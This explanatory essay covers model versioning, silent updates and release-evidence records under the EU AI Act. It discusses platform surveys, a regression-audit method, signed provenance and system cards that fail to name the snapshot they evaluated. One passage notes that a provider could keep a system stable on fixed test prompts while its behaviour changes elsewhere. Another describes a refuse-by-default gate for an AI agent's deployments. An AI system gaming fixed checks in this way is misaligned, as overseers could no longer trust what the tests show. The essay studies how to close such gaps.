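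Article 72, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*, requires providers to collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's lifetime so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. Providers must base this monitoring on a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. According to *Article 72 post market monitoring by providers*, the Commission must issue guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

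Performance data can show the effect of an unrecorded change but can't always identify the cause, as Zhang and Esposito found with their interview agent.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which don't undergo a conformity assessment. A company that builds on one therefore has no assessed version of the model to compare with a changed one. For the most capable of these models, those that may pose systemic risk, the nearest equivalent is the model report described in the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to help show compliance.

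A signatory sends the report to the Commission's AI Office. The report describes the available versions of the model and how their risks and safeguards differ, and gives the signatory's argument that the risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this argument has been materially undermined, for instance because further training or new tools have changed the model's capabilities. If it makes such a change deliberately, it must update the report before release. It must also update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

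The Code thus ties the report to the argument about risk. A developer that concludes the argument still holds can release a new snapshot under the old report, and outsiders have no fixed threshold for checking that conclusion.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what AI companies disclose about changes to deployed models, raises this objection to current frameworks generally. It argues that the frameworks attach duties to terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" but rarely specify what measurable change in behavior would count.

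Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge one number, a compute threshold in the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which they describe as an indicative test for substantial modification under Article 25. This is partly wrong, because Article 25 concerns who becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The guidelines use the threshold to decide when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result. The threshold is one third of the compute used to train the original, so a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would need more than about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations of further training to cross it. They are right that the threshold has limited reach. A new system prompt or safety filter can change what users receive without any further training, so it would not cross any compute threshold.

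### Three triggers instead of "material change"

Abraham and Bucknall propose to replace the vague terms with three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a benchmark suite, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
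| Drift | Behavior on a large set of prompts moves beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter, retrieval, routing or tool access | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because any change to the system prompt counts, regardless of its effect. It would also produce the most notices, many of them about harmless edits. This is presumably why the trigger carries only a light duty.

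The other two triggers depend on thresholds that don't exist yet. Abraham and Bucknall offer numerical thresholds only as illustrations and leave open which behaviors matter and how much drift is too much, so regulators would still have to argue about the values. Detecting drift would also depend heavily on the test prompts. A text-only test might have missed OpenAI's September fix for an image-encoding bug.

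If the tests are fixed, a provider could also keep its system stable on the reference prompts while the system's behavior changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders access to unpublished ones. They expect this to reduce the problem but not remove it.

### Showing that an update is no worse

A change plan needs a test that can tell an acceptable update from a harmful one. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, presents a method called DISCERN that compares the current model $f$ with its proposed replacement $g$ on the same live inputs. Let the loss $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The quantity of interest is the difference in error rates,

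$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\ell(g(X),Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

where $X$ is an input and $Y$ its correct answer. A positive $\Delta$ means that the update is worse.

If both models give the same answer to an input, they are both right or both wrong, and that input contributes nothing to $\Delta$. All the difference comes from inputs on which they disagree. With $\rho$ as the share of such inputs,

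$$|\Delta| \le \rho.$$

Suppose a company updates a classifier that sorts customer messages and will accept a loss of up to one percentage point in accuracy. If the two versions disagree on 0.6% of messages, accuracy can fall by at most 0.6 points, even if the old version was right on all of those messages. The company can show this without knowing any correct answers. If the versions disagree on more than 1% of messages, people label a random sample of the disagreements, and the method estimates $\Delta$ from those labels.

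The method can return "safe," meaning that $\Delta$ is below the chosen tolerance, or "regression," meaning that $\Delta$ is above zero. At 95% confidence, the chance of ever issuing a false verdict during the audit is at most 5%, even if the team checks the results continuously and stops at the first verdict. Ordinary fixed-sample tests lose their guarantee when people use them this way.

Balachandran tested the method on replayed data with known answers. In the main trials, it caught 651 of 660 regressions of at least two points within 5,000 inputs and raised no alarms in 2,406 runs where the update was no worse. With a tolerance of one point, 56% of the audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. Where the versions disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, the median audit needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labeling every input.

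One result counts against relying only on lists of permitted change types. Storing a model's weights at lower precision, a common way to make it cheaper to run, barely affected accuracy. Halving the rank of the weight matrices, another way to compress a model, lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points. An engineer might have listed both as "efficiency changes" and exempted them together.

The guarantee assumes that the mix of inputs stays stable. When Balachandran simulated sudden shifts, the standard method's 95% interval missed the changing value it was meant to capture in 15.9% of runs. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 inputs reduced misses to 6.5% of windows. The choice of which disagreements to label must not depend on the outcome, so a team can't select cases because customers complained about them. Both versions of the system must also be available to run side by side, so a customer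 can't make the comparison if the provider has withdrawn the old model.

A larger restriction is that the strict method covers only systems whose answers can be scored as predictions. The language models in the trials had at most 1.4 billion parameters and performed classification tasks. The theory does not cover open-ended replies from the support agent, because two differently worded replies may be equally good and someone has to judge them. Overall accuracy also does not cover everything the AI Act requires. The hiring tool's provider could use the method to get a separate verdict for each demographic group, but only for groups the provider has identified beforehand.

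Small losses that each pass as safe can also add up to a large one over several updates. Balachandran shows how to limit the chance of any false verdict over a series of updates. But ten correct verdicts, each with a tolerance of one point, still allow a total loss of almost ten points if each update is compared only with the version before it. A provider that wants to stay close to the assessed system should keep that version and compare every later one with it as well.

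Each audit produces an evidence record with the tolerance, the confidence level, the final intervals, the verdict and when it was reached, the number of labels and how the method chose them, and the results for each group. A third party can recalculate from the logged data whether the verdict was justified. Balachandran presents the record as the kind of log that Articles 12 and 72 provide for, but does not claim legal compliance. His list of the record's contents includes no identifier for either model, so a team using the record in a release would have to add hashes of both versions.

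## What delivery platforms record about a release

A team that wants to add model hashes to an audit record like Balachandran's usually has to get them from the platform that builds or hosts the system. In Azarang's case, a wiring error left the identity fields empty in the fourteen evidence records, even though the team had taken care to build its own record tying evidence to content hashes. Azarang surveyed 47 platforms to find out what a team gets without building anything itself. He also examined 30 public code repositories to see whether published evidence confirms the checks that their pipelines are claimed to run.

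### Default, opt-in and absent

Twenty of the 47 are build-and-deploy platforms such as GitHub Actions, GitLab and Jenkins, which release software of any kind. The other 27 host or manage models and agents, among them Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, Hugging Face and the platforms of OpenAI and Anthropic. Azarang looked in each platform's public documentation for four records:

- a hash of the package or model file
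- the name of the person who approved a deployment, with the time
- provenance, meaning where a build, model or agent configuration came from
- a content hash covering the full system configuration

Azarang gave each record one of three labels. A record is "default" if the platform stores it whenever someone uses the relevant function. For example, GitHub Actions computes a hash for every package that a team uploads with a recent version of its upload step. A record is "opt-in" if someone has to add or switch on a separate feature, as with GitHub's build attestations, which require an extra step in the pipeline. A record is "absent" if the pages Azarang consulted don't describe it. He lists those pages, so anyone can refute an "absent" label by naming a page he missed that describes the record.

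Whether logging is on by default matters most to someone who examines the records later. The most complete deployment log among the agent platforms records the person and time for each event, but it is off by default. A customer who turns it on after an incident cannot recover entries for earlier events.

Azarang had all 188 answers graded twice, with the first grades hidden during the second pass, and the two passes agreed on 150. Some disagreements were caused by vocabulary. In one pass, the grader found no approval record on Bitbucket because they searched for the word "approval", which Bitbucket doesn't use. Bitbucket's deployment summary does show who triggered a manual step and when, so the final label was "default".

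This double grading is a limited check because Azarang, the preprint's only author, used Anthropic's Claude for both passes. Two sessions of similar models can misread a page in the same way, and Anthropic was one of the vendors they graded. Azarang stored a hash and a date for every page, so a later survey can tell whether a grade differs because the page changed or because the same page was judged differently.

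### Approvals without hashes

The final counts show how many platforms fall under each label.

| Record | Build-and-deploy platforms (20): default / opt-in / absent | Model and agent platforms (27): default / opt-in / absent |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the package or model | 5 / 4 / 11 | 7 / 2 / 18 |
| Approver and time | 13 / 2 / 5 | 8 / 5 / 14 |
| Provenance | 0 / 6 / 14 | 11 / 3 / 13 |
| Hash of the full configuration | 0 / 0 / 20 | 0 / 2 / 25 |
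| Numbered version of the configuration | No count given | 16 / 2 / 9 |

On build-and-deploy platforms, an auditor is more likely to find a record of who approved a release than a hash of the approved package. Thirteen of the 20 platforms store the approver by default, and only five store a hash of the package.

Model and agent platforms keep worse approval records. Over half keep none, typically because they have no approval step separate from deployment. Several record who requested a deployment but not who approved it. One overwrites its "last modified by" field with every edit, so the name may belong to someone who made a minor edit months after the release.

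These platforms do better on provenance, which 11 of the 27 record by default. But Amazon's SageMaker, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure ML link a model to its origins by storage address rather than by hash, so the link stays the same if someone replaces the file at that address. Azarang found one exception, NVIDIA's catalog, which provides signed models with a list of components for each hash, but only for models NVIDIA itself publishes.

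The survey's main finding is that no platform hashes the full configuration by default, but this depends on how strictly one reads "full". The two grading passes disagreed on four of the 27 model and agent platforms. In the first pass, the grader knew what Azarang expected to find and rated all four "default". In the blind pass, they were rated "opt-in" or "absent". Azarang used the stricter rating each time. He argues, fairly, that a grader biased toward his hypothesis would have made the opposite mistake. Still, on the looser reading, four platforms would count as hashing the full configuration by default.

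Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computers, computes a single hash over the weights, prompt template, system prompt and parameters, but not the serving settings around them. That hash covers most of what could change in a simple chatbot with no tools or document store, but it would miss the support agent's refund tool.

The survey covers documentation, so it can't show what platforms store. If vendors overstate what their products do, the counts in the "default" column, including the 16 for numbered versions, are too high. A platform could also compute a configuration hash without documenting it, but a customer could hardly rely on it.

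### How version 7 can change

Some platforms number each version of an agent. Anthropic's managed agents, for example, put the model, instructions, tools and skills under a single version number. If the support agent's evaluation record and run records all show version 7, and the platform keeps its promise never to alter a version, the company has decent evidence that it is running what it tested. But the number doesn't prove that the contents stayed the same, so the company has to trust the platform on that.

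An agent can also change while its revision record stays the same. Each revision of an agent on Vertex AI is immutable, according to Google's documentation, but it stores a set of storage addresses. If someone overwrites the support agent's package at one of those addresses, revision 7 still contains the same address, which now leads to different code. Vertex AI also has unversioned settings, and a change to one of them applies to every revision, including old ones.

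Deployments on Vercel, a platform for hosting web applications, are also immutable, but a team can redirect their requests to another model by setting routing rules at a gateway between its applications and the model providers. Someone can edit these rules without opening the support agent's project, and the deployment keeps its identifier because nobody has redeployed it.

Dify, a tool for building AI applications, lets users delete old entries from the publishing history, so an auditor who wants to inspect version 7 might find only version 9.

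*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), which Azarang cites, found that about 41% of changes to model weights appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation. The people who uploaded the models chose those names. A platform that assigns version numbers automatically should record changes more reliably, at least for the components it stores.

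### OpenAI's retreat from versioning

Azarang expected one of the 16 platforms, OpenAI's, to drop out before the end of the year. OpenAI let customers store instructions on its servers as prompt objects, each with an identifier and a version number, and assemble agents from on-screen blocks in Agent Builder. When Agent Builder came out, OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) listed "no versioning" among the problems developers had faced until then. Eight months later, on 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down prompt objects, Agent Builder and Evals, its platform for running evaluations. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 30 November as the date for all three.

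Agent Builder closed on that date, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI spegne Agent Builder*. It is less certain that the prompt objects closed too. Infobae's *OpenAI cerrará el 30 de noviembre Agent Builder* (2026), published the day before, still reported that they would close on schedule with Evals, but TecnoAndroid's account of the shutdown covers only Agent Builder.

The change may improve records of instructions. OpenAI tells developers to move their prompts into their application code, where the hash of the source covers them. That hash is better evidence than a version number on someone else's server. If Azarang repeats his survey, OpenAI's entry for numbered versions may fall to "absent" even as the records of its more careful customers improve.

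Tests that customers saved in Evals were on OpenAI's servers, and Infobae warns that exporting an agent's code doesn't include them. The exported agent also isn't an exact copy. Infobae cites a developer, Suraj Khaitan, who advises teams to set up credentials and connections to other services again and to retest the agent's behavior. A company that evaluated its agent in September and didn't copy its records could therefore reach a spring audit with a valid approval but no test results, and with an agent that differs slightly from the one it approved.

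Azarang has committed to repeating the survey by February 2027, so his counts are best read as describing August 2026. He has also registered a study of promotions at a second organization. He fixed its predictions before the first promotion and kept its results out of this preprint.

### What 30 repositories declare and what they publish

A team gets at least the platform's default record, and many teams add their own checks. Azarang graded 30 public GitHub repositories by what their release pipelines require, to see whether the added checks leave evidence that an outsider can use.

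| Depth | Required before a release |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Approval by an entitled person, without evidence |
| 2 | A passing automated check, with a result that identifies no particular package |
| 3 | A passing check, with a result bound to a content hash |
| 4 | The same as depth 3, plus an approval that refers to that hash |

Every repository got one grade for declared depth, based on the files that define its pipeline, and another for realized depth, based on what it has published, such as release files, their hashes and attestations. A binding counts only if it contains a hash. By that rule, the pipeline with the fourteen empty fields would reach only depth 2, no matter how strict its gate is.

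Azarang chose 15 of the repositories because they had adopted build attestations, so all 15 declare depth 3. Five of them realize it, meaning that anyone can take a file from one of their release pages, look up its hash and find a signed statement of how the file was built. Two do not, because their files have hashes but no attestation that Azarang could find. The realized depth of the remaining eight can't be determined.

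For seven of those eight, the reason is that they publish their built packages to a package registry, a separate download site, rather than to their GitHub release pages. The attestation step in the pipeline applies to those packages. The release pages offer only the source code archives that GitHub generates automatically, and GitHub computes no hash for these. The attestations may well exist on the registries, where Azarang didn't look, but a reader who starts from the release page has nothing to check and no link to follow. Azarang doesn't explain the eighth.

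Azarang reports the result both as five out of 15 and as five out of the seven cases that could be checked. Either way, the numbers are too small to support a general rate. They also depend partly on a rule he introduced late. He first gave seven of the eight undetermined cases a measured grade, then changed it to "undetermined" after an outside reviewer's check led him to see that they had no uploaded files. I think the correction was right, but neither grading pass had found close to eight undetermined cases on its own. The five successes are firmer, since both passes identified the same five.

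The other 15 repositories came from a list of popular projects. Five declare only an approval, six declare a check that isn't bound to a package, and four declare a bound check. Most do what they declare or fall one step short of it. One does more than it declares, publishing hashes and attestations that no gate in its pipeline requires.

All of this concerns ordinary software packages, on a platform that hashes uploads by default. Some of the 30 projects are agent frameworks, but none releases a full agent configuration as its product. Azarang couldn't run the same study on agent platforms because they publish no comparable evidence.

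### What signatures add

The attestations in this study belong to a family of tools that trace software back to its source. SLSA is a specification for build attestations, in-toto is a framework for recording every step between source code and release, and model signing does something similar for a trained model's files. Suppose the company with the support agent used all three, and that the agent included its own small classifier for sorting messages.

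1. The build service compiles the package, computes its hash and signs a statement of which source it used and which package came out. SLSA defines what belongs in this statement. At its higher levels, the build service has to produce the statement itself, in isolation, so that a developer can't forge it.
2. The project's owner signs a layout in in-toto, which lists the expected steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step then signs a record of the files that went in and came out, with their hashes. If testing is one of the steps, its record shows which package the team tested.
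3. A signing tool hashes each of the classifier's files, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list.
4. Before installation, a verifier recomputes the hashes, checks the signatures and compares the steps with the layout. If someone swapped the package after the tests, its hash differs and the check fails.

This would fix most of the gaps in Gavrilov and Ylli's pipeline. It would also have protected projects from the March 2025 attack if they had verified the component's signed origin rather than just trusting its tag.

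But it would not have stopped Tuesday's promotion of the support agent. The package was the same as on Monday, so all its signatures would have been valid. The hosted model behind an alias had changed, but the company has no files of that model to sign. The build also excludes instructions edited in a web console and documents kept in a live store. A team can add these by hand as further inputs to a step, but the tools don't require it. Azarang notes that the evidence formats have an optional field for the identity of the thing tested, but that no platform fills it by default.

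The tools also don't check whether the required steps make sense. The in-toto specification leaves it to the project's owner to make sure a layout is sound. If the layout has no evaluation step, verification still passes as long as everyone did what the layout required.

An AI bill of materials would help with the missing components. It is a machine-readable list of an AI system's parts, modeled on existing lists for software libraries. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2026) describes extending SPDX, one of the existing formats, to AI. A complete list would at least show an auditor what the system is supposed to contain. Comparing a list from the evaluation with one from production also requires a declaration of which entries must match and which may differ. Azarang finds no such declaration in the existing approaches.

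### Can better tools close the gap?

People who build these tools can reasonably answer that the missing record is an unfinished engineering task. Sixteen platforms already store a numbered version of the configuration, and hashing it would take a few lines of code. Two platforms offer a partial configuration hash as an option, and Ollama hashes part of the configuration by default. A successor to the current SPDX standard has reached the release-candidate stage. The repository study also gives some reason to think that hashing by default leads to complete records. On GitHub, where hashing is the default, five of the seven adopters that Azarang could check had complete evidence.

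Azarang largely agrees. He says his finding will no longer apply once a major platform starts to emit a hash of the full configuration by default.

I find this convincing for everything a platform stores itself. Anthropic could hash the instructions and tool definitions in a managed agent's version at any time. A platform that stores addresses has more to do, because it must fetch what is at each address, hash it, and check again later. The hard case is another company's model that the platform calls through an alias. The provider would have to disclose which snapshot answered, ideally in a signed statement with every response. This is technically easy, but the provider has to decide to do it, and customers can't get the same information through better tools of their own.

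A hash also covers only what someone thought to include in the record. Azarang concedes that two systems with identical hashes can still behave differently because of something the record omits.

### A gate that refuses

Even a complete record does little good if the pipeline doesn't check it, as the fourteen empty fields show. Some organizations enforce checks on such records for ordinary software. Gavrilov and Ylli mention that Google runs a system that admits a program to production only if its signed provenance identifies reviewed source code and an isolated build.

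Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, describes a gate for a newer situation, in which an AI agent has written some software and wants to deploy it. The agent has no permission to deploy anything. It has to go through a hub that refuses by default:

1. The agent asks to deploy. The hub issues a random identifier for this request and lists the evidence that it needs.
2. The agent collects signed statements from three separate services, which cover the automated tests, the code review and a security scan. Each statement includes the request's identifier and an expiry time. The agent can carry these statements but can't forge them, because it doesn't have the services' keys.
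3. The hub checks that every signature is valid, that every statement belongs to this request, that none has expired and that none is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule. In the example, the tests must have passed and must cover at least 80% of the code, two people must have approved, no review comment may be open, and the scan must have found no serious vulnerability.

If any check fails, the agent can't deploy. Otherwise the hub either deploys or gives the agent narrow permission to do so, and adds the decision and its evidence to a log that reveals later edits.

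This gate would have caught a missing test report or one borrowed from an earlier request, but it is less clear whether it would have caught Azarang's fault. In the printed example, the test service's statement contains the request's identifier, a passing test result and the coverage, but no hash of the package. The hub can therefore match the evidence to a request but not to the package that was tested. If the service tested one build and the agent submitted another, the example's rule would accept the submitted build, unless another part of the system ties the request to a package. A small fix would be to include the package's hash in each statement and have the rule require every hash to match the package that the hub is about to install.

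Expiry times reduce the risk of changes between the check and the deployment but, as Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges, don't eliminate it. They suit checks that are quick and easy to repeat, such as looking up whether a license is still valid. Rerunning a long evaluation of the support agent every five minutes is impractical, so it makes more sense to keep evaluation results valid for as long as the configuration's hash stays the same.

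The gate is a proof of concept, for which Salfeld-Nebgen gives examples but no measurements. It also depends on the three services issuing true statements and on someone writing the right rule. A signature proves only that the test service made a statement, so the tests themselves could still be poor.

### Failures outside the boundary

Gavrilov and Ylli's pipeline ran 36 times in production between 27 July and 3 September 2026, and its two main failures occurred outside what a gate on the package would have checked. The platform refused three of the runs, but only because another rollout was still in progress. By then the script had published the new web pages, so users had new pages with old server code until the next successful upload.

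In one of the two failures, the background worker kept running the previous release. On 19 August the team changed the release command to restart the worker after every release. They chose to restart it every time because the alternative was maintaining a list by hand of the code the worker loads, and they expected the list to go out of date.

The other failure concerned settings, which each server fetches only at deployment. If someone later edits the central settings file, the running servers keep the old values, even after the application restarts, until the team deploys again or replaces the servers.

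In an AI system, one of those settings might name the model. After such an edit, an auditor who read the central file would find the new model, while every user was still talking to the old one. If one of the two servers then failed and the platform replaced it, the replacement would presumably fetch the new settings, and the company would be running two models at once without having promoted anything.

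Gavrilov and Ylli advise other teams to include everything that a release changes in its promotion. For the support agent, this means the settings, the instructions, the document store and the model behind the alias, some of which are on other companies' servers. The settings are the easiest to include. Each server can log a hash of the values it has loaded, so that a mismatch between two servers, or between a server and the central file, would show up on the same day.

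## Whether published safety evaluations can be traced to served models

A company can hash its own settings and instructions, but for a model on someone else's servers, it has to rely on what the developer publishes. Large developers usually release a new model with a system card, or model card, that reports the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. To rely on such a card, the company with the support agent needs to know that the card describes the model now answering its customers.

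Abraham and Bucknall examined whether anyone outside the developer can establish that the model being served is the one that was evaluated. They are concerned about silent updates, which are undisclosed changes to a model or the system around it that materially affect what users get. Behavior may also differ between a developer's products, because its chatbot may not run the same version of the model as its API, the interface that customers' programs use to call the model.

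### Nine developers, seven hosts and 29 questions

The study covers nine developers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covers seven hosts, which run models from several developers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

Abraham and Bucknall assessed the developers with 29 questions on versioning, changelogs, chatbots, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. Four more questions apply only to hosts. A single rater answered all the questions using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, a date and a passage for each score. Where documentation had changed or was inadequate, they used archived copies from up to a year earlier.

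A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores but didn't score the providers again, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed. The zeros in the scorecard are better supported than the other scores, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for a counterexample whenever no developer met a criterion.

OpenAI has the highest total, 23 of 37 points, and Meta the lowest, 8. The totals are a poor guide to whether an evaluation can be traced, because a long notice period before retiring a model can earn three points, while naming the evaluated snapshot earns one. Anthropic, the only developer to get the point for naming the snapshot, comes third. Meta's score is also low partly because its API was in preview or had a waiting list for parts of the study.

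### The test for a chain of custody

A chain of custody, in this setting, is an unbroken link from the model that the developer tested to the one it serves. For each developer, Abraham and Bucknall took the most recent public safety report and asked three questions:

1. Does the report name a unique identifier for the version tested?
2. Can an outsider still call that version through the API?
3. Does the report describe the method in enough detail for someone to repeat the evaluation?

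All three answers must be yes. The analysis also covers whether an outsider can confirm that an API response comes from the evaluated snapshot, and which content policy applied to that snapshot. It found no complete chain at any of the nine developers. It doesn't give the number of reports that failed on each question, but the scorecard shows where most of the problems are.

| What an outsider can find | Developers |
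|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| The evaluated snapshot, named in the safety report | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

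The developers evaluate their models, and six document substantial new evaluations for major releases. Most of their reports do not name the exact version tested.

The zero in the last row depends on a strict reading of the question. The scoring guide words it as whether public information lets someone map the deployed model to a published evaluation. A customer could arguably do that by matching names, if a report names a fixed snapshot and the API returns the same name. Abraham and Bucknall ask for more than this. They want a mechanism to verify that the served weights, system prompt and filter settings match the evaluated ones. The name in an API response can't verify that, because the provider writes it.

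They also found no developer that ties its content policy to a particular model version. This seems less serious, since such a policy mainly sets rules for customers. But it would matter if the developer had graded the model's replies against a policy that it later changed.

The second and third questions concern whether anyone can repeat the evaluation. Setting a model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduces variation between runs, but it doesn't keep the same snapshot in service. Customers can't always use that setting. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, to omit the temperature setting. Anthropic promises not to retire the model before 9 November 2027, so outsiders have at least a year to rerun tests on it.

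### GPT-5

GPT-5 is among the best-documented models in the sample. OpenAI published about forty pages on it, with safety scores for several variants in each category of harmful content. The *GPT-5 System Card* labels the fast models gpt-5-main and gpt-5-main-mini, and the reasoning models gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini. But API customers can call dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and Abraham and Bucknall point out that OpenAI doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced the scores.

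A customer can partly infer which published scores apply to a served model. OpenAI says API users have direct access to the thinking model, so the gpt-5-thinking scores are the relevant ones. If `gpt-5-2025-08-07` was the first snapshot released, it is probably the tested version or close to it. But a developer might test a late candidate and release a slightly later one, and the customer couldn't tell from these names whether that had happened.

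People who use ChatGPT have less information about which model is answering them. Once they reach their usage limits, OpenAI switches them to a mini version, and the system card focuses mainly on the full-size models. None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot was running.

### Claude Opus 4.7

According to All Things How, Anthropic published the Claude Opus 4.7 system card on 16 April 2026, and the model's API name is `claude-opus-4-7`. The name has no date, but Anthropic has used this format for fixed snapshots since Claude 4.6. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic states in the card that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. An outsider can therefore match the card to a model they can call, whereas doing so for GPT-5 requires guesswork.

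Abraham and Bucknall still consider the criterion only partly met. For some tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic reports the highest score from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. If three snapshots scored 41%, 55% and 48% on a hacking test and Anthropic released the third, the card would show 55% rather than the released snapshot's 48%.

Reporting the maximum score is a sensible way to judge danger, because if 55% is low enough, so is 48%, but it is a poor way to identify the model. An outsider who reran the test on the released snapshot and got 48% couldn't tell whether the gap came from reporting the maximum, from the safeguards or from a later change to the model. They also couldn't query the internal snapshot that scored 55%. Anyone who cites the card for the served model has to check which kind of result each number is.

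### What newer cards add

OpenAI continued to use family-style labels in 2026. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) identifies the model only as gpt-5.4-thinking. OpenAI has become more exact about versions of the cards themselves. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and added a dated change log six days later, with a clarification of which alignment evaluations it had built after training. An auditor can use the log to see what changed in the card and when, but still needs the snapshot's name to connect the card to a model.

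Abraham and Bucknall note that Google also used family names in its card for Gemini 3 Pro. In the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google reports how refusals and safety scores changed from Gemini 3 Pro. Without snapshot names, a reader can't tell exactly which versions Google compared.

Anthropic now releases some models as pairs. In June 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, alongside Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with different safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic reports an alignment assessment of Mythos 5 and infers that Fable 5's alignment will be similar because the two share a model. That inference is reasonable for the weights, but people who use Fable 5 also get its safeguards, which differ from those of the model that was assessed.

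Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair is dated 9 June. Two days later, Anthropic revised the description of one of those safeguards, which concerns the development of frontier language models. In the revised text, as transcribed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the safeguard triggers a fallback to an Opus model, so a customer can send a request to Fable 5 and get an answer from a different model. Anthropic disclosed the change, but a log that contains only the requested model name would misidentify the model that answered whenever a request triggered the fallback.

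Some of Anthropic's risk conclusions also depend on its assessment of another model. The May card for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that catastrophic risk remains low and that the model doesn't advance beyond Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 itself, but a reader tracing the conclusion about Opus 5 still needs to know which version of Fable 5 Anthropic assessed.

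The names of the latest models don't make tracing easier, because none of the eight API names on TecAdmin's list of November releases contains a date. They include `claude-fable-5-2`, `gpt-6.2-astra` and `gemini-4-carbon`.

### A name that stayed the same for ten releases

DeepSeek has offered a model under the name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall traced ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. When DeepSeek moved customers to version 2.5, it explained in its changelog that it had kept the name for compatibility.

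DeepSeek announced these releases, so they weren't silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition. An auditor can look up which release was live if the evaluation record contains the model's name and the test date. With only the name, the results could describe any of the ten releases.

Other companies redirect model names too. Google's auto-updated alias for a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version, and Groq sends requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. This keeps customers' programs working when a company retires a model.

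Changelogs help only if providers record more than launches in them. Eight of the nine developers had a changelog or release notes, but only two used them to flag safety-relevant changes.

### One model from several hosts

Customers can often get the same model from more than one company, and the developer's model card may not describe all of these services. For example, Azure OpenAI has a content filter on by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. GPT-5 can therefore behave differently depending on which service a customer uses.

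Hosts may also store the weights at different levels of precision. Together AI discloses that it serves gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the MXFP4 format, which uses about four bits per weight. Groq serves the same weights but doesn't disclose the format. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to publish this information for individual models. Balachandran's reassuring result on lower precision came from much smaller models, so a customer of either host would need to run its own tests.

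Abraham and Bucknall give two further examples, both about retirement dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed it on Bedrock until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere withdrew a version of its Command R model in September 2025, and Bedrock's retirement date for it was eleven months later. A later retirement date doesn't show that a model behaved differently, although Abraham and Bucknall present both examples as cases of materially different behavior. It could even help an outsider repeat an old evaluation through a host after the developer has withdrawn the snapshot, though they would still have to allow for the host's filters and number format.

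### Terms that restrict benchmarking

An outsider who can't inspect a served model can at least rerun the published tests, unless the terms of service forbid it. Abraham and Bucknall count six developers whose terms restrict benchmarking. Cohere explicitly prohibits using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly cover benchmarking.

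The figure of six therefore combines one explicit ban with five clauses that a court might read more narrowly. Their example of enforcement is from July 2025, when Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access under such a clause and press reports mentioned benchmarking among its concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic would act against a university or a customer testing its own agent. Such evaluators can't tell from the wording whether they would lose access, which would end the evaluation.

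As a remedy, Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for good-faith benchmarking in research, auditing or governance. To qualify, evaluators might have to publish their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial intent. The last condition could exclude a paid auditor, or the support company checking its own supplier, although both have good reason to run such tests.

### Replicate's hashes

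Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps older versions available under their hashes. Abraham and Bucknall call this the strongest link to a fixed version in their sample. In their view, an evaluator can record the hash with the test results and call the same hash later to verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the evaluated one. They treat this as proof that companies can tie an evaluation to a served model, and conclude that the links missing elsewhere are mostly missing by choice.

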